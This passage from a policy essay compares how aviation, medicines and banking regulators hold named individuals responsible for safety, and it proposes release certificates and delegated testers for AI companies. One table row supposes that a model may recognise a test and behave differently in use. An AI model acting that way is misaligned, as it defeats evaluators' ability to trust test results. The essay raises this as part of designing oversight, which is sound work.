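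A manager who tells a unit member "sign this or you're finished" would clearly break this law, but one who says nothing and gives her a 2% rise while her colleagues get 4% probably would not, because the motive would be hard to prove. On a salary of $150,000, the difference is $3,000 in the first year, and it persists because later rises build on the lower salary.

Unit members must report interference to an office at their own company. That office investigates and sends the case to the FAA with its findings and any mitigating factors. The FAA therefore learns about many cases from the accused person's employer.

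### What the expert panel found at Boeing

After the crashes, Boeing's board set up a safety committee in 2019. In 2021 the company appointed a chief aerospace safety officer, who reported to the chief engineer, and separated the administration of the delegated unit from the design engineers and the business units. In 2022 it gave unit members an ombudsperson.

The expert panel required by the 2020 act spent a year examining the results. Its members included people from NASA, the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions. They conducted more than 250 interviews, read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and studied seven surveys. In February 2024, they published 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

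The FAA's panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them. Managers could still punish unit members through their salaries and furlough rankings. Some unit members said their managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns.

Some delegated engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. An engineer's company supervisor also took part in the annual audit of the engineer's delegated work, so the same person could help judge how well the engineer represented the FAA and decide the engineer's pay at Boeing.

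Boeing's channels for ordinary safety reports had a similar problem. Managers who decided on pay and discipline might also have to investigate reports from within their own reporting chain. Employees doubted that Speak Up, the company's reporting portal, was anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that managers recorded and resolved these reports systematically. Reports that don't reach safety staff weaken an SMS, because the staff can't use them to identify patterns.

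The FAA advises companies to make a safety management system (SMS) part of their normal business rather than a separate system. At Boeing, employees told the panel that the new system was not supposed to disturb existing safety programmes. Boeing measured how many people had completed its SMS training but not what they had learned. Product safety made up only about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

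FAA employees also described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the delegated unit members and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either. A unit member who resists pressure from Boeing achieves little if the company can get a more senior person at the FAA to overrule her.

The panel relied mainly on interviews, so its findings don't show how common retaliation was. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the employees it interviewed beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. In September 2024, the FAA said in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it agreed with all 53 recommendations and was tracking their completion.

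### How Boeing regained its authority

The FAA took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, but left the rest of Boeing's delegated authority in place. When that authority came up for renewal in May 2022, the FAA extended it for three years instead of the usual five, partly because it wanted Boeing's delegated inspectors to have more independence and face less interference.

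In August 2023, FAA oversight officials asked their superiors to let Boeing issue the certificates again. They cited steady improvement in quality, although the FAA's data showed that inspectors were finding more problems per inspection. They also did not know that the FAA was still investigating allegations of undue pressure, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). Boeing had reported 34 such allegations to the FAA. Before senior officials could approve the request, a panel covering an unused door blew out of a new 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024.

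The FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its own policy required 54. But inspectors often chose what to audit based on their own experience, and rarely worked outside the main weekday shift. Inspectors at the 787 factory did not ask for Boeing's data on which areas and shifts produced the most faulty work. The DOT Office of Inspector General also found that the FAA had not assessed whether Boeing's SMS was effective.

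The inspector general wanted measurable criteria for letting Boeing issue certificates again, and the FAA agreed to set them by 30 September 2025. On 29 September, it began a trial in which the FAA and Boeing issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA (2025)). After eight months of data showed comparable findings in both sets of weeks, the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July. It had already renewed Boeing's wider delegation for another three years in May 2025.

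The alternating weeks were a sensible test because both groups inspected aircraft from the same production lines. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results and had a strong incentive to be careful. The trial also covered the final check of finished aircraft, whereas the MCAS failure began in the design. The results would also match if both groups missed the same defect.

The FAA has kept more of the design work for itself. When approving the smaller 737 MAX-7 in August, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It also plans to keep monitoring Boeing's SMS and safety culture.

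### Delegated testers at an AI company

An AI company could set up an airline-style safety office without waiting for a law. For example, a researcher who accidentally gave a test agent internet access could report the mistake in confidence, and safety staff could look for similar cases. The company would have to keep its promise not to punish honest mistakes, and no regulator would check that it did.

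Delegated inspection at an AI company would require a public authority to delegate the work. Certain employees would certify to that authority that they had tested a particular model and that the results met a published standard. The company would pay these testers, unlike the assessors from METR and other organisations whom companies have agreed to embed.

In the launch case, such a standard might require the safeguards to stop at least 98% of attempts to plan an attack on industrial control software. The delegated tester runs 400 attempts, and if more than eight succeed, she can't sign and the company can't launch. The chief executive might still ask a more agreeable colleague to repeat the test, or complain to her superiors at the authority, so every result, including failed tests, would have to go to the authority.

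Like a safety case, the certificate would have to cover one way of deploying the model. Otherwise, the company could extend the model after the test and repeat the MCAS mistake. The tester should also list the assumptions behind the result, such as how much skill and time an attacker has, and report any evidence that contradicts them.

Her employer's influence over her pay would be harder to remove. The authority could approve her appointment and dismissal, just as the European Data Protection Supervisor must consent before an EU institution dismisses its data protection officer. A pay scale agreed with the authority would prevent a manager from quietly giving her a smaller rise. But she may want to return to research at the company one day, and a pay scale would not ensure that her former colleagues wanted her back.

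AI has one advantage over aviation, because someone else can repeat a test on an exact copy of the model. If the company reports that eight of 400 attempts succeeded, the authority could run another 40 and expect about one success. Six successes would be very unlikely by chance and would give the authority good reason to investigate. If the authority could run all 40 attempts at once and each took 20 hours, the check would take less than a day. A tester under pressure from a manager to produce a better result could also point out that the authority might repeat her work.

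No existing authority is obviously ready to do this. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute both employ people who can test frontier models. But developers give them access voluntarily, and neither can block a release. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers and fine them, but it has sought outside contractors to help with technical testing. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious AI incidents, though its main expertise is in disasters such as fires and earthquakes.

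An authority would need fewer specialists than the companies have, but enough to decide which results to question and to repeat the tests itself. It would also have to pay them enough to keep them, since the companies whose results they check would be eager to hire them.

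## Legally accountable persons in drug safety and manufacturing

Like the FAA, European medicines regulators can't check every product themselves. They hold company employees in two roles personally accountable, rather than delegating regulatory powers to employees as the FAA does. The qualified person (QP) certifies each batch of a medicine before the company may sell it. The qualified person for pharmacovigilance (QPPV) oversees the company's system for detecting side effects once patients are taking the medicine.

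| | QP | QPPV |
|---|---|---|
| When the work takes place | before each batch goes on sale | for as long as the medicine is on the market |
| Main question | did the company make and test this batch as it should? | does the company find, assess and report side effects? |
| Power to stop a sale | yes, by withholding a signature | no, but must give regulators the information they need to act |
| Number required | at least one per manufacturer | exactly one per monitoring system |
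| Qualifications | a specified degree and practical experience | adequate knowledge, which the company assesses |

### What the QP certifies

A regulator's permission to sell a medicine, called a marketing authorisation, also specifies how the company must make and test it. The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires the Qualified Person (QP) to certify in a register that each batch complies with the law and with that authorisation. The register must remain available to inspectors for at least five years.

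The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of its guide to good manufacturing practice, describes how a Qualified Person (QP) certifies a batch of medicine for release. Staff first check how the factory made and tested the batch. The batch stays in quarantine, behind physical barriers or software locks, until the QP certifies it and the company can move it into saleable stock. The one-page certificate identifies the product, the batch and the destination countries. It also includes a one-sentence statement of compliance, the QP's name and signature, and the date.

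A British accident in 1972, three years before European countries created the office, shows why individual batches matter. Several patients at a hospital in Plymouth died after receiving contaminated glucose solution. The manufacturer's steriliser had not properly heated the bottles on its lower shelves. The temperature record showed that something was wrong, but the factory released the batch anyway. A signatory who had to examine that record would have had a good chance of stopping the release.

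Annex 16 leaves ultimate responsibility for a medicine's safety, quality and efficacy with the company that holds the marketing authorisation, and the QP does not certify that the medicine is safe in general. In 2018, European regulators recalled many batches of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, because the active ingredient from a Chinese supplier contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. The supplier had changed its manufacturing process in 2012. Because the required tests did not include one for NDMA, contaminated batches passed them all, and QPs certified those batches for years.

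### What the QP may take from others

Annex 16 requires the QP to ensure only three things personally: that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the register records the decision. The QP may delegate 21 other tasks but remains responsible for them. These include confirming that the records are complete, that the test results meet the specification, and that any investigation has gone far enough to support certification.

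Much of this evidence comes from other companies. If one factory makes the tablets and another packs them, a QP at the first can sign to confirm that factory's part of the work, and the two QPs must agree in writing who is responsible for what. For ingredients from further away, the QP may rely on an outside auditor's report. But someone must assess and approve that report in writing, and the QP should know the result of any audit critical to quality before certifying the batch. Medicines from outside the EU must also be fully tested in an EU country, unless the EU has an arrangement with the exporting country that waives this.

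Annex 16 gives the QP limited discretion when manufacturing goes wrong. Suppose a tablet must contain between 95% and 105% of the labelled dose, and a mixer ran for 14 minutes instead of the authorised ten. If the tablets test at 99%, the QP may still certify the batch, provided the company investigates thoroughly, corrects the cause and concludes that the effect on quality is negligible. This discretion does not apply if they test at 92%, however good the explanation. The QP can therefore accept some departures from procedure without having to negotiate over the limits.

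### Why a manager can't sign instead

A factory director can't simply overrule a Qualified Person (QP) who won't certify a batch, because selling it without certification would be illegal. The director can't certify it himself either, unless he is also a QP.

Most managers are unlikely to meet the European Union directive's requirements for a Qualified Person (QP). A QP normally needs at least four years of university study in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related science, covering 12 subjects from analytical chemistry to toxicology. They also need two years' experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer, or less after a longer degree. The regulator can ask for more information about the person before it licenses the factory. If the company replaces its QP unexpectedly, it must inform the regulator immediately.

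The same law leaves the company several ways to put pressure on the QP. The company hires the QP and sets the QP's pay. It must enable the QP to do the job, for example by providing the necessary facilities, but the directive's articles on QPs do not prohibit a bonus that rises with the number of batches shipped. They also do not limit the grounds for dismissal, whereas EU law does so for data protection officers.

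A company with two QPs can also ask one to certify a batch that the other has rejected. The register records certifications, but neither the directive nor Annex 16 requires it to record refusals, so an inspector might see the second QP's signature without learning that the first had refused. In a small company, the licence holder and the QP may be the same person, because the directive lets a licence holder with the right qualifications act as its own QP.

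The Qualified Person (QP) is better protected against being overruled than against being dismissed or lacking information. A manager can't ship a batch without the QP's signature, but can leave the QP too little time to review the records properly, for example by handing over 60 sets on the last afternoon of the month.

### Penalties for signing wrongly

The directive leaves discipline to each country, which must enforce the QP's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. A country may suspend a QP as soon as it opens proceedings. In Britain, which kept the role after leaving the EU, the medicines regulator can bar a company from using a QP who lacks the qualifications or neglects the duties. Professional bodies can also discipline QPs who are members.

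Each country disciplines its own QPs, so it is hard to say how often they lose their posts or face prosecution. A European database lists inspectors' findings against factories but does not record action against individual QPs. There is also little evidence that having a QP prevents harm. Every drug manufacturer in the EU must have one, so researchers have no comparison group, as with airline safety offices.

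The United States is a rough comparison, because its rules give a company's quality control unit, rather than a certified individual, the power to approve or reject a batch. American medicines are not obviously worse, but comparing recall rates in the two places wouldn't isolate the effect of requiring an individual's signature, because those rates also depend on how often inspectors visit and what companies must report.

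In the United States, an executive can be guilty of a misdemeanour over unsafe food or medicines without having known about the violation, provided they had the authority to prevent or correct it. The Supreme Court confirmed this doctrine in 1975, in a case about rats in a food warehouse. In 2007, three Purdue Pharma executives pleaded guilty under it over misleading claims about the painkiller OxyContin. They paid $34.5 million between them and received probation and no prison time.

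The doctrine places responsibility on the people who control a company's money and priorities, whereas a QP becomes responsible by signing for a batch. Prosecutors have rarely used the doctrine, and usually years after the harm, while a QP has to decide whether to certify a batch before it goes on sale.

### The person who watches for side effects

Clinical trials may involve only a few thousand patients, so they can miss a side effect that harms one person in 20,000. Doctors and patients report such effects once the medicine is on sale, and someone at the company must notice the pattern. Article 104 of EU Directive 2001/83/EC requires each company that markets a medicine to have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (QPPV) for this purpose.

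Module I of the *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2012), from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates drug regulation in the EU, gave detailed guidance on the qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (QPPV). An English version published by Romania's medicines agency, ANM (2013), requires the QPPV to be an individual who lives and works in the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. The company gives regulators the QPPV's name and contact details. Regulators must be able to reach the QPPV at any hour, with a deputy available during absences. A QPPV without basic medical training must have the help of someone who has it.

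The guidance says the QPPV should be able to get data from the company's side-effect database at any time. If that requires a database specialist, the company must make one available outside office hours. Managers must tell the QPPV about new safety concerns, relevant trials and planned audits, and the QPPV should be able to trigger an audit. If the company plans to buy another firm's medicines, it should tell the QPPV early enough to assess the effect on monitoring, and the QPPV can request changes to the safety clauses in the contract.

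The QPPV's authority is less precisely defined. The company must ensure that the QPPV has "sufficient authority" to influence its safety monitoring and the related quality system. A job description and an organisation chart must define the post, so an inspector can see how far below the chief executive the QPPV ranks, but the company decides that rank. The QPPV may also work for several companies if there is time to do each job properly.

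Unlike a Qualified Person (QP), the Qualified Person Responsible for Pharmacovigilance (QPPV) can't stop a sale by withholding a signature. The QPPV's power depends on a regulator that can change the product's warnings or suspend its authorisation. The QPPV must answer that regulator's questions fully and promptly, and provide other information relevant to the balance of benefits and risks. An executive who wants to hide a pattern of adverse reactions from the regulator therefore has to persuade the QPPV to break a personal duty.

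Roche, a Swiss drug company, was already required to have a QPPV when British inspectors found in 2012 that it had not assessed about 80,000 reports from an American patient-support programme for possible side effects. The reports included about 15,000 deaths, many of which may have resulted from the patients' illnesses. European reviewers concluded the following year that the missing reports did not change the balance of benefits and risks for the medicines concerned. Even a QPPV with full access to the safety database won't find reports that another department holds and doesn't recognise as safety data.

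### The 2026 reform of EU medicines law

Both offices are about to get a new legal basis. The European Parliament approved a general reform of medicines law on 25 November 2026 (Euronews, *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?*, 2026). The Parliament and the Council must still sign the new directive and regulation, which take effect 20 days after official publication (CursDeGuvernare, *Noi norme europene pentru industria pharma*). The EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition until 2028, during which national laws implementing the current directive will still matter.

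The EU's pharmaceutical reform aims mainly to prevent shortages, speed up approvals and encourage new medicines. It moves the qualification requirements for the Qualified Person (QP) into an annex but brings no "real relief" from them, according to *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, a report for manufacturing specialists.

### Britain's senior managers regime

British banking regulators apply personal responsibility more broadly. After the 2008 crisis they struggled to punish the people who had run failed banks, because executives could say that a committee had made the decision or that someone else was in charge. The regulator fined only one HBOS executive, Peter Cummings, who ran corporate lending.

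The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016, is meant to establish in advance who is responsible. A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior post such as chief executive or chief risk officer. It must also write a statement of that person's responsibilities and a map of how responsibilities fit together across the bank. If the bank then breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but it must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect.

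Senior managers under the regime answer for how they run an area, mostly after something has gone wrong. They don't certify each loan or product, as a QP does each batch. This suits activities that nobody could check one at a time, but it gives managers less support when they refuse something. A bank manager has to argue that a business is becoming too risky, whereas a QP can point to a batch that fails its specification.

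The regulators have brought few cases under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a colleague he had helped recruit. They later banned him for misleading them about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. Both cases concerned Staley's own conduct, not his management of the bank's risks.

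The case of Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of the bank TSB, is more relevant to a safety function. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. Before the move, Abarca had accepted a supplier's incomplete assurances that it was ready. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined him £81,620. TSB had already paid fines of £48.65 million. Annex 16 allows a Qualified Person (QP) to rely on other people's work only with continuing assurance that this is justified, and Abarca's case shows that an individual can be fined for failing in a similar duty.

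The regime may have worked despite the small number of penalties, since managers who fear a fine may behave better without ever receiving one. In the PRA's own 2020 review, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought that the regime had improved behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell their supervisor that its rules work, and the survey could not show what firms would have done without the rules.

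The government and regulators now want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). On 22 April 2026, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in financial markets, published their first changes (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SM&CR Phase 1 reforms*, 2026). The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists changes to criminal record checks, statements of responsibilities and the rule that lets someone cover a senior manager's absence for 12 weeks without approval.

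Larger changes need legislation. Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026) expects the government to remove the Certification Regime from statute, along with its requirement that firms recertify certain less senior staff every year. The regulators could then write lighter rules.

Prior approval does not seem to be a serious bottleneck. In the latest published quarter, the FCA decided 99.7% of applications within the three-month legal limit. Three months would still be a long wait for an AI company that releases a new model about every three months, so it would need an already approved deputy.

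### Whether a signature makes refusal easier

An employee with a personal duty can tell an impatient manager, "I would be certifying something false," which does not invite an argument about judgement the way "I think we should wait" does. The duty also applies to any successor, who would take the same risk by signing the same certificate.

How much this helps depends on how likely a false statement is to be discovered. Suppose a QP thinks that refusing a batch carries a 10% chance of losing her job, and that finding another would cost her £40,000 in pay. The expected cost of refusing is £4,000. If she signs a bad batch and is found out, she could lose her career as a QP and £300,000 in later earnings. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the expected cost of signing is £3,000, so she is financially better off signing. At 5%, it is £15,000, and she is better off refusing. Most people also care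 about patients, but these invented figures show why a severe penalty does little without inspections.

The FCA forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their employees. If an AI company made an employee personally liable but promised to cover every fine, it would remove most of the deterrent, although it could reasonably pay the employee's legal costs.

People are most likely to become scapegoats when they have more responsibility than power. A head of safety might sign a certificate based on tests for which she had too few staff, and then take the blame when the model causes harm. Annex 16 reduces this danger by keeping ultimate responsibility for the medicine with the company, and the American doctrine reduces it by requiring that the accused had authority to act. An AI law could do both. It could penalise a certifier for a statement she knew to be false or made carelessly, and hold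 the chief executive responsible if he denied her the resources to check it.

People who face personal penalties may also protect themselves with paperwork. A certifier can demand a signed memo from everyone involved, and a company may produce 500 pages that no director reads. Such records help investigators, but a safety team that spends its last week before a launch collecting signatures has less time to test the model. A short certificate with a fixed list of statements at least makes clear which records matter.

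Personal liability and strict qualifications may leave too few people willing and able to do the job. That would delay products and tempt companies to share signatories, who would spend less time on each decision. But scarcity also gives signatories more bargaining power, because a QP who could find another job within a month has much less to fear from refusing to sign. Refusing would be especially risky at AI companies because most people with experience of testing frontier models work for a handful of employers, and a reputation for blocking launches could follow someone to all of them.

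### A certificate for releasing a model

California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act put their duties on companies, and neither requires a named employee to certify a model before release. If a future law did, the certificate could follow the form in Annex 16. It would give the model's name and version instead of the batch number, list the permitted users and tools instead of the destination countries, and end with the certifier's name, signature and the date.

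Choosing what she would certify is harder. The table uses the launch case again, on the assumption that the company's safety framework contains the same 98% standard the delegated tester applied.

| Proposed statement | Can someone verify it today? |
|---|---|
| The model and safeguards I tested are those the company will release | Yes, by comparing digital fingerprints of the files and settings |
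| The team completed every test that the framework required when testing began | Yes, from the test logs, if the framework names the tests |
| The safeguards stopped at least 98% of 400 attempted attacks | Yes, by repeating the test on an exact copy |
| The annex lists every failed test, departure from procedure and staff objection | Partly, because logs can reveal a missing test but not an objection that someone made aloud |
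| The company will not give the model new tools without another certificate | Partly, because later records can reveal a breach but nobody can verify a promise in advance |
| The tests found the most dangerous things the model can do | No, because users may find better ways to draw out its abilities |
| The model will behave in use as it did in the tests | No, because it may recognise a test and act differently |
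| The chance of a catastrophe is below the company's limit | No, because nobody has an accepted way to measure it |

The certifier should not sign the last three statements, because she can't know whether they are true. If the law required her to sign them, she would either refuse every model or learn to treat her signature as a formality.

She could instead certify the work behind them. For dangerous abilities, she could write that six testers spent 600 hours trying to get help with such an attack, list their methods and report their best result. For behaviour in use, she could list the checks for signs that the model had recognised a test. The directors would then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable and sign that decision themselves. This resembles the division of responsibility in medicines, where the QP certifies a batch and the company remains responsible for the product.

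A certificate limited to checkable facts could be accurate even when the model was dangerous, just as valsartan passed its tests while it contained NDMA. The head of safety therefore still needs to give the directors her opinion, including suspicions she can't prove. She should not be penalized for an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong, because she would then stop making forecasts.

An AI certifier would also lack a standard approved by an outside body, which every QP has. A regulator approves the specification for a medicine, and the manufacturer can't relax it after a bad test. An AI company writes its own safety framework and could lower the required 98% to 90% the week before a launch. The certificate should therefore name the version of the framework in force when testing began, and the company should need an outside authority's agreement to use a weaker one.

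In the launch case, suppose the safeguards stop only 372 of 400 attempts, or 93%. The certifier can't sign the statement about the 98% limit, even if the engineers think the result is a fluke. The engineers can correct a fault in the test and run it again, but the annex must include both results. The chief executive can't sign in her place if the law requires, say, two years' experience of testing frontier models. He might ask another qualified employee to sign, the same problem that arises in a company with two QPs. To prevent this, the law could require the company to record every refusal in the register, with reasons, and the next certifier to respond to it.

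A refusal to certify would cost an AI company far more than it usually costs a drug manufacturer. A Qualified Person (QP) who rejects one batch of tablets may leave the company with dozens of others to sell, whereas an AI certifier who refused a release would hold up the whole product. The certifier would therefore need stronger protection than a QP has, and a legal duty that also covers smaller updates.

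After releasing a model, an AI company would need someone with duties like a QPPV's. Authorities would have that person's name and could call at any hour about an attack. This person would have access to incident reports and usage logs, including those held by customer support, and could trigger an audit. If the person who certified the model also held this job, she would have to report evidence against her own certificate when the safeguards failed more often in use than in her tests. A small company might still want to combine the two roles, since she knows the model best.

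## Independent safety directors on the board

If a certificate covers only checkable facts, the directors must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and few boards include anyone who could judge that without help. One remedy is to appoint directors who are independent of management and understand the danger, and to give them a committee that deals only with safety.

### Independence and expertise

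An independent director is a board member who is not an employee and has no tie to the company that could compromise their judgement. Stock exchanges define those ties in detail. On the New York Stock Exchange, a director isn't independent if the company employed them in the past three years, or paid them more than $120,000, excluding director's fees, in any 12 months of that period.

A safety expert director is a board member who has worked on the kind of danger the company creates, for example by running reactors or by testing AI models for dangerous abilities. A board safety committee oversees those dangers on the board's behalf.

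A director may have independence or technical expertise but not both. A retired banker may pass every test of independence without ever having read a report on an AI model's abilities. Ilya Sutskever understood OpenAI's models as well as anyone when he sat on its board in 2023, but as chief scientist he worked for the chief executive whom the board oversaw. Listed American companies must disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert, but no similar rule requires them to disclose whether anyone on a safety committee can understand a safety test.

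### The duty to monitor

OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware courts have held since the *Caremark* case in 1996 that directors must make a good-faith effort to learn about serious problems in the company. Directors can be liable if they set up no system for reporting such problems to the board, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore it. Until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019, courts dismissed most of these shareholder claims early.

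That case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. In 2015 its products spread listeria, three people died, and the company recalled everything it had on sale. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report contamination. Managers had received several warnings, but the board's minutes contained no sign that directors had discussed them. The directors answered that Blue Bell followed food regulations and that managers told them about operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because neither gave the board its own system for monitoring a danger that was "mission critical" to a company selling only food.

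A frontier developer's directors would struggle to argue that the safety of its models was any less critical. But directors breach the duty only by acting in bad faith, so a committee that meets every quarter, reads the wrong reports and misses the danger will usually have satisfied it. Shareholders also sue on the company's behalf, for the company's losses, so there might be little to recover if a model helped someone black out a city but the developer's sales held up.

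In a 2023 case about the head of human resources at McDonald's, a Delaware court held that senior executives, like directors, have a duty of oversight within their own areas. A head of safety who ranks as a corporate officer may therefore be legally obliged to report serious warning signs to her superiors or the board, and she can cite that duty if the chief executive objects.

### BP after Texas City

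On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review. BP appointed a panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state.

The Baker panel reported in January 2007 that BP had relied too much on measures of personal safety, such as how often workers fell or cut themselves. A refinery can go for years with few injuries while its valves corrode, so injury rates are a poor measure of process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances inside the pipes and tanks.

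The panel recommended that BP's board engage an independent monitor for at least five years. In 2007, BP chose Duane Wilson, a panel member, who reported directly to the board's committee on safety, ethics and the environment. Few AI companies today have both a board safety committee and an outside expert who reports to it.

Wilson's remit covered BP's five US refineries, which the panel had also examined. Progress at the refineries was slow. In October 2009 the federal workplace safety agency proposed a record fine of $87 million, largely because BP had not corrected hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to fix after the explosion.

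On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Wilson's remit did not cover drilling.

A wider remit might not have saved the rig. The crew misread a pressure test a few hours before the blowout, and an expert who visited a few times a year would probably not have been there. But he might have noticed that the drilling business was repeating the refineries' mistake of treating a low injury rate as evidence that the operation was safe. Executives from BP and Transocean were on the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work.

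In November 2010 BP added a safety expert, Frank Bowman, to its board. Bowman, a retired admiral, had run the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme and served on the Baker panel. BP created a central safety division at about the same time, put its specialists inside the operating businesses and let them intervene in the work. The number of serious leaks and similar events that BP reported fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. Bowman can't take much of the credit for this, because he had only one vote on the board, while the new division had people on site every day. BP also sold two large refineries in 2013, including Texas City.

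### Boeing's safety committee

Boeing's directors created their Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, after the 737 MAX accidents, with a retired admiral as its first chair. Shareholders sued over the board's earlier conduct. They alleged that no committee had been responsible for aircraft safety, that the audit committee had concentrated on financial risks, and that the directors had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. In September 2021 a Delaware judge applied *Marchand* and let the main claim proceed.

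Boeing settled two months later, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Insurers paid the company $237.5 million, so the directors paid nothing themselves. Boeing agreed to appoint another director with experience of aviation, engineering or product safety, and to keep at least three such directors on the board. By then the board included John Richardson, who had run the Navy's reactor programme, and Stayce Harris, a former airline pilot.

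The door panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines aircraft in January 2024, when the committee was more than four years old. Workers at Boeing's factory near Seattle had opened the panel the previous September to repair rivets, and had closed it without putting back four bolts. Nobody had recorded the opening, so no inspector checked the work. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its workers adequately. It also found that compliance problems with Boeing's procedure for removing parts went back at least ten years.

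No director could have noticed four missing bolts, but a committee could have read a one-page summary of ten years of trouble with one procedure, and three experts on the board would have understood it. It isn't publicly known whether they ever received such a summary. The accident suggests that expert directors depend on someone below them to pick out the information they most need, though one accident doesn't show that the committee was useless.

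### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had unusual power in 2023 because they ran the nonprofit that controlled the business. The three outside directors owned no shares in the company. On 17 November, they and Ilya Sutskever dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

The directors were entitled to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last. They gave employees and investors little explanation. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to lose money, because the dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, changed his mind and signed the letter. Within five days Altman had his job back, and all but one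 of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

According to OpenAI's summary, a later review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion and had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman gave it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors could not have overseen safety properly even before the crisis.

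Dismissing a chief executive is also a clumsy response to a disagreement about one model. It threatens everyone's job and shares, and staff will want to know why. A month's delay does much less harm and comes with a specific reason, so directors might be able to use the power to order one.

### The memorandum of October 2025

OpenAI gave that power to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee began as an advisory group that included Altman, who left it in 2024. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) described a panel of four, all OpenAI directors.

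In October 2025 OpenAI restructured to raise money more easily. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. The memorandum signed with the California Attorney General (2025) includes these terms.

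| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | which decisions count as safety and security |
| The committee's chair | sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and may observe all the company's board and committee meetings | the chair has no vote there |
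| Approval | a contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions on safety and security | the public has not seen the contract |
| Releases | the committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds | how the committee would learn that it should |
| Resources | the company supplies the staff and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles disputes | nearly all of that board also sits on the company's board |
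| Changes | the attorney general gets advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | how far in advance |

Delaware obtained similar commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Senior people from the company must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review large changes such as a sale of control. Neither side can end the memorandum alone. The committee has no duty to tell the attorney general when it disagrees with management over a model, whereas a British nuclear operator must tell its regulator when it rejects its safety committee's advice.

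The rule that directors may consider only the mission is stricter than the duty in *Marchand*, which doesn't cover motives, but it may constrain directors less than it seems to. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely vote for an early launch because the model might speed up medical research, or because a less careful competitor would otherwise launch first. According to Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit governance, the boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety because the mission doesn't explicitly mention it (Fortune, 2026). The rule does forbid directors to argue that a delay would cost shareholders money, which makes that argument awkward to record in the minutes, but directors could still have it in mind when they vote.

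### Two requested delays

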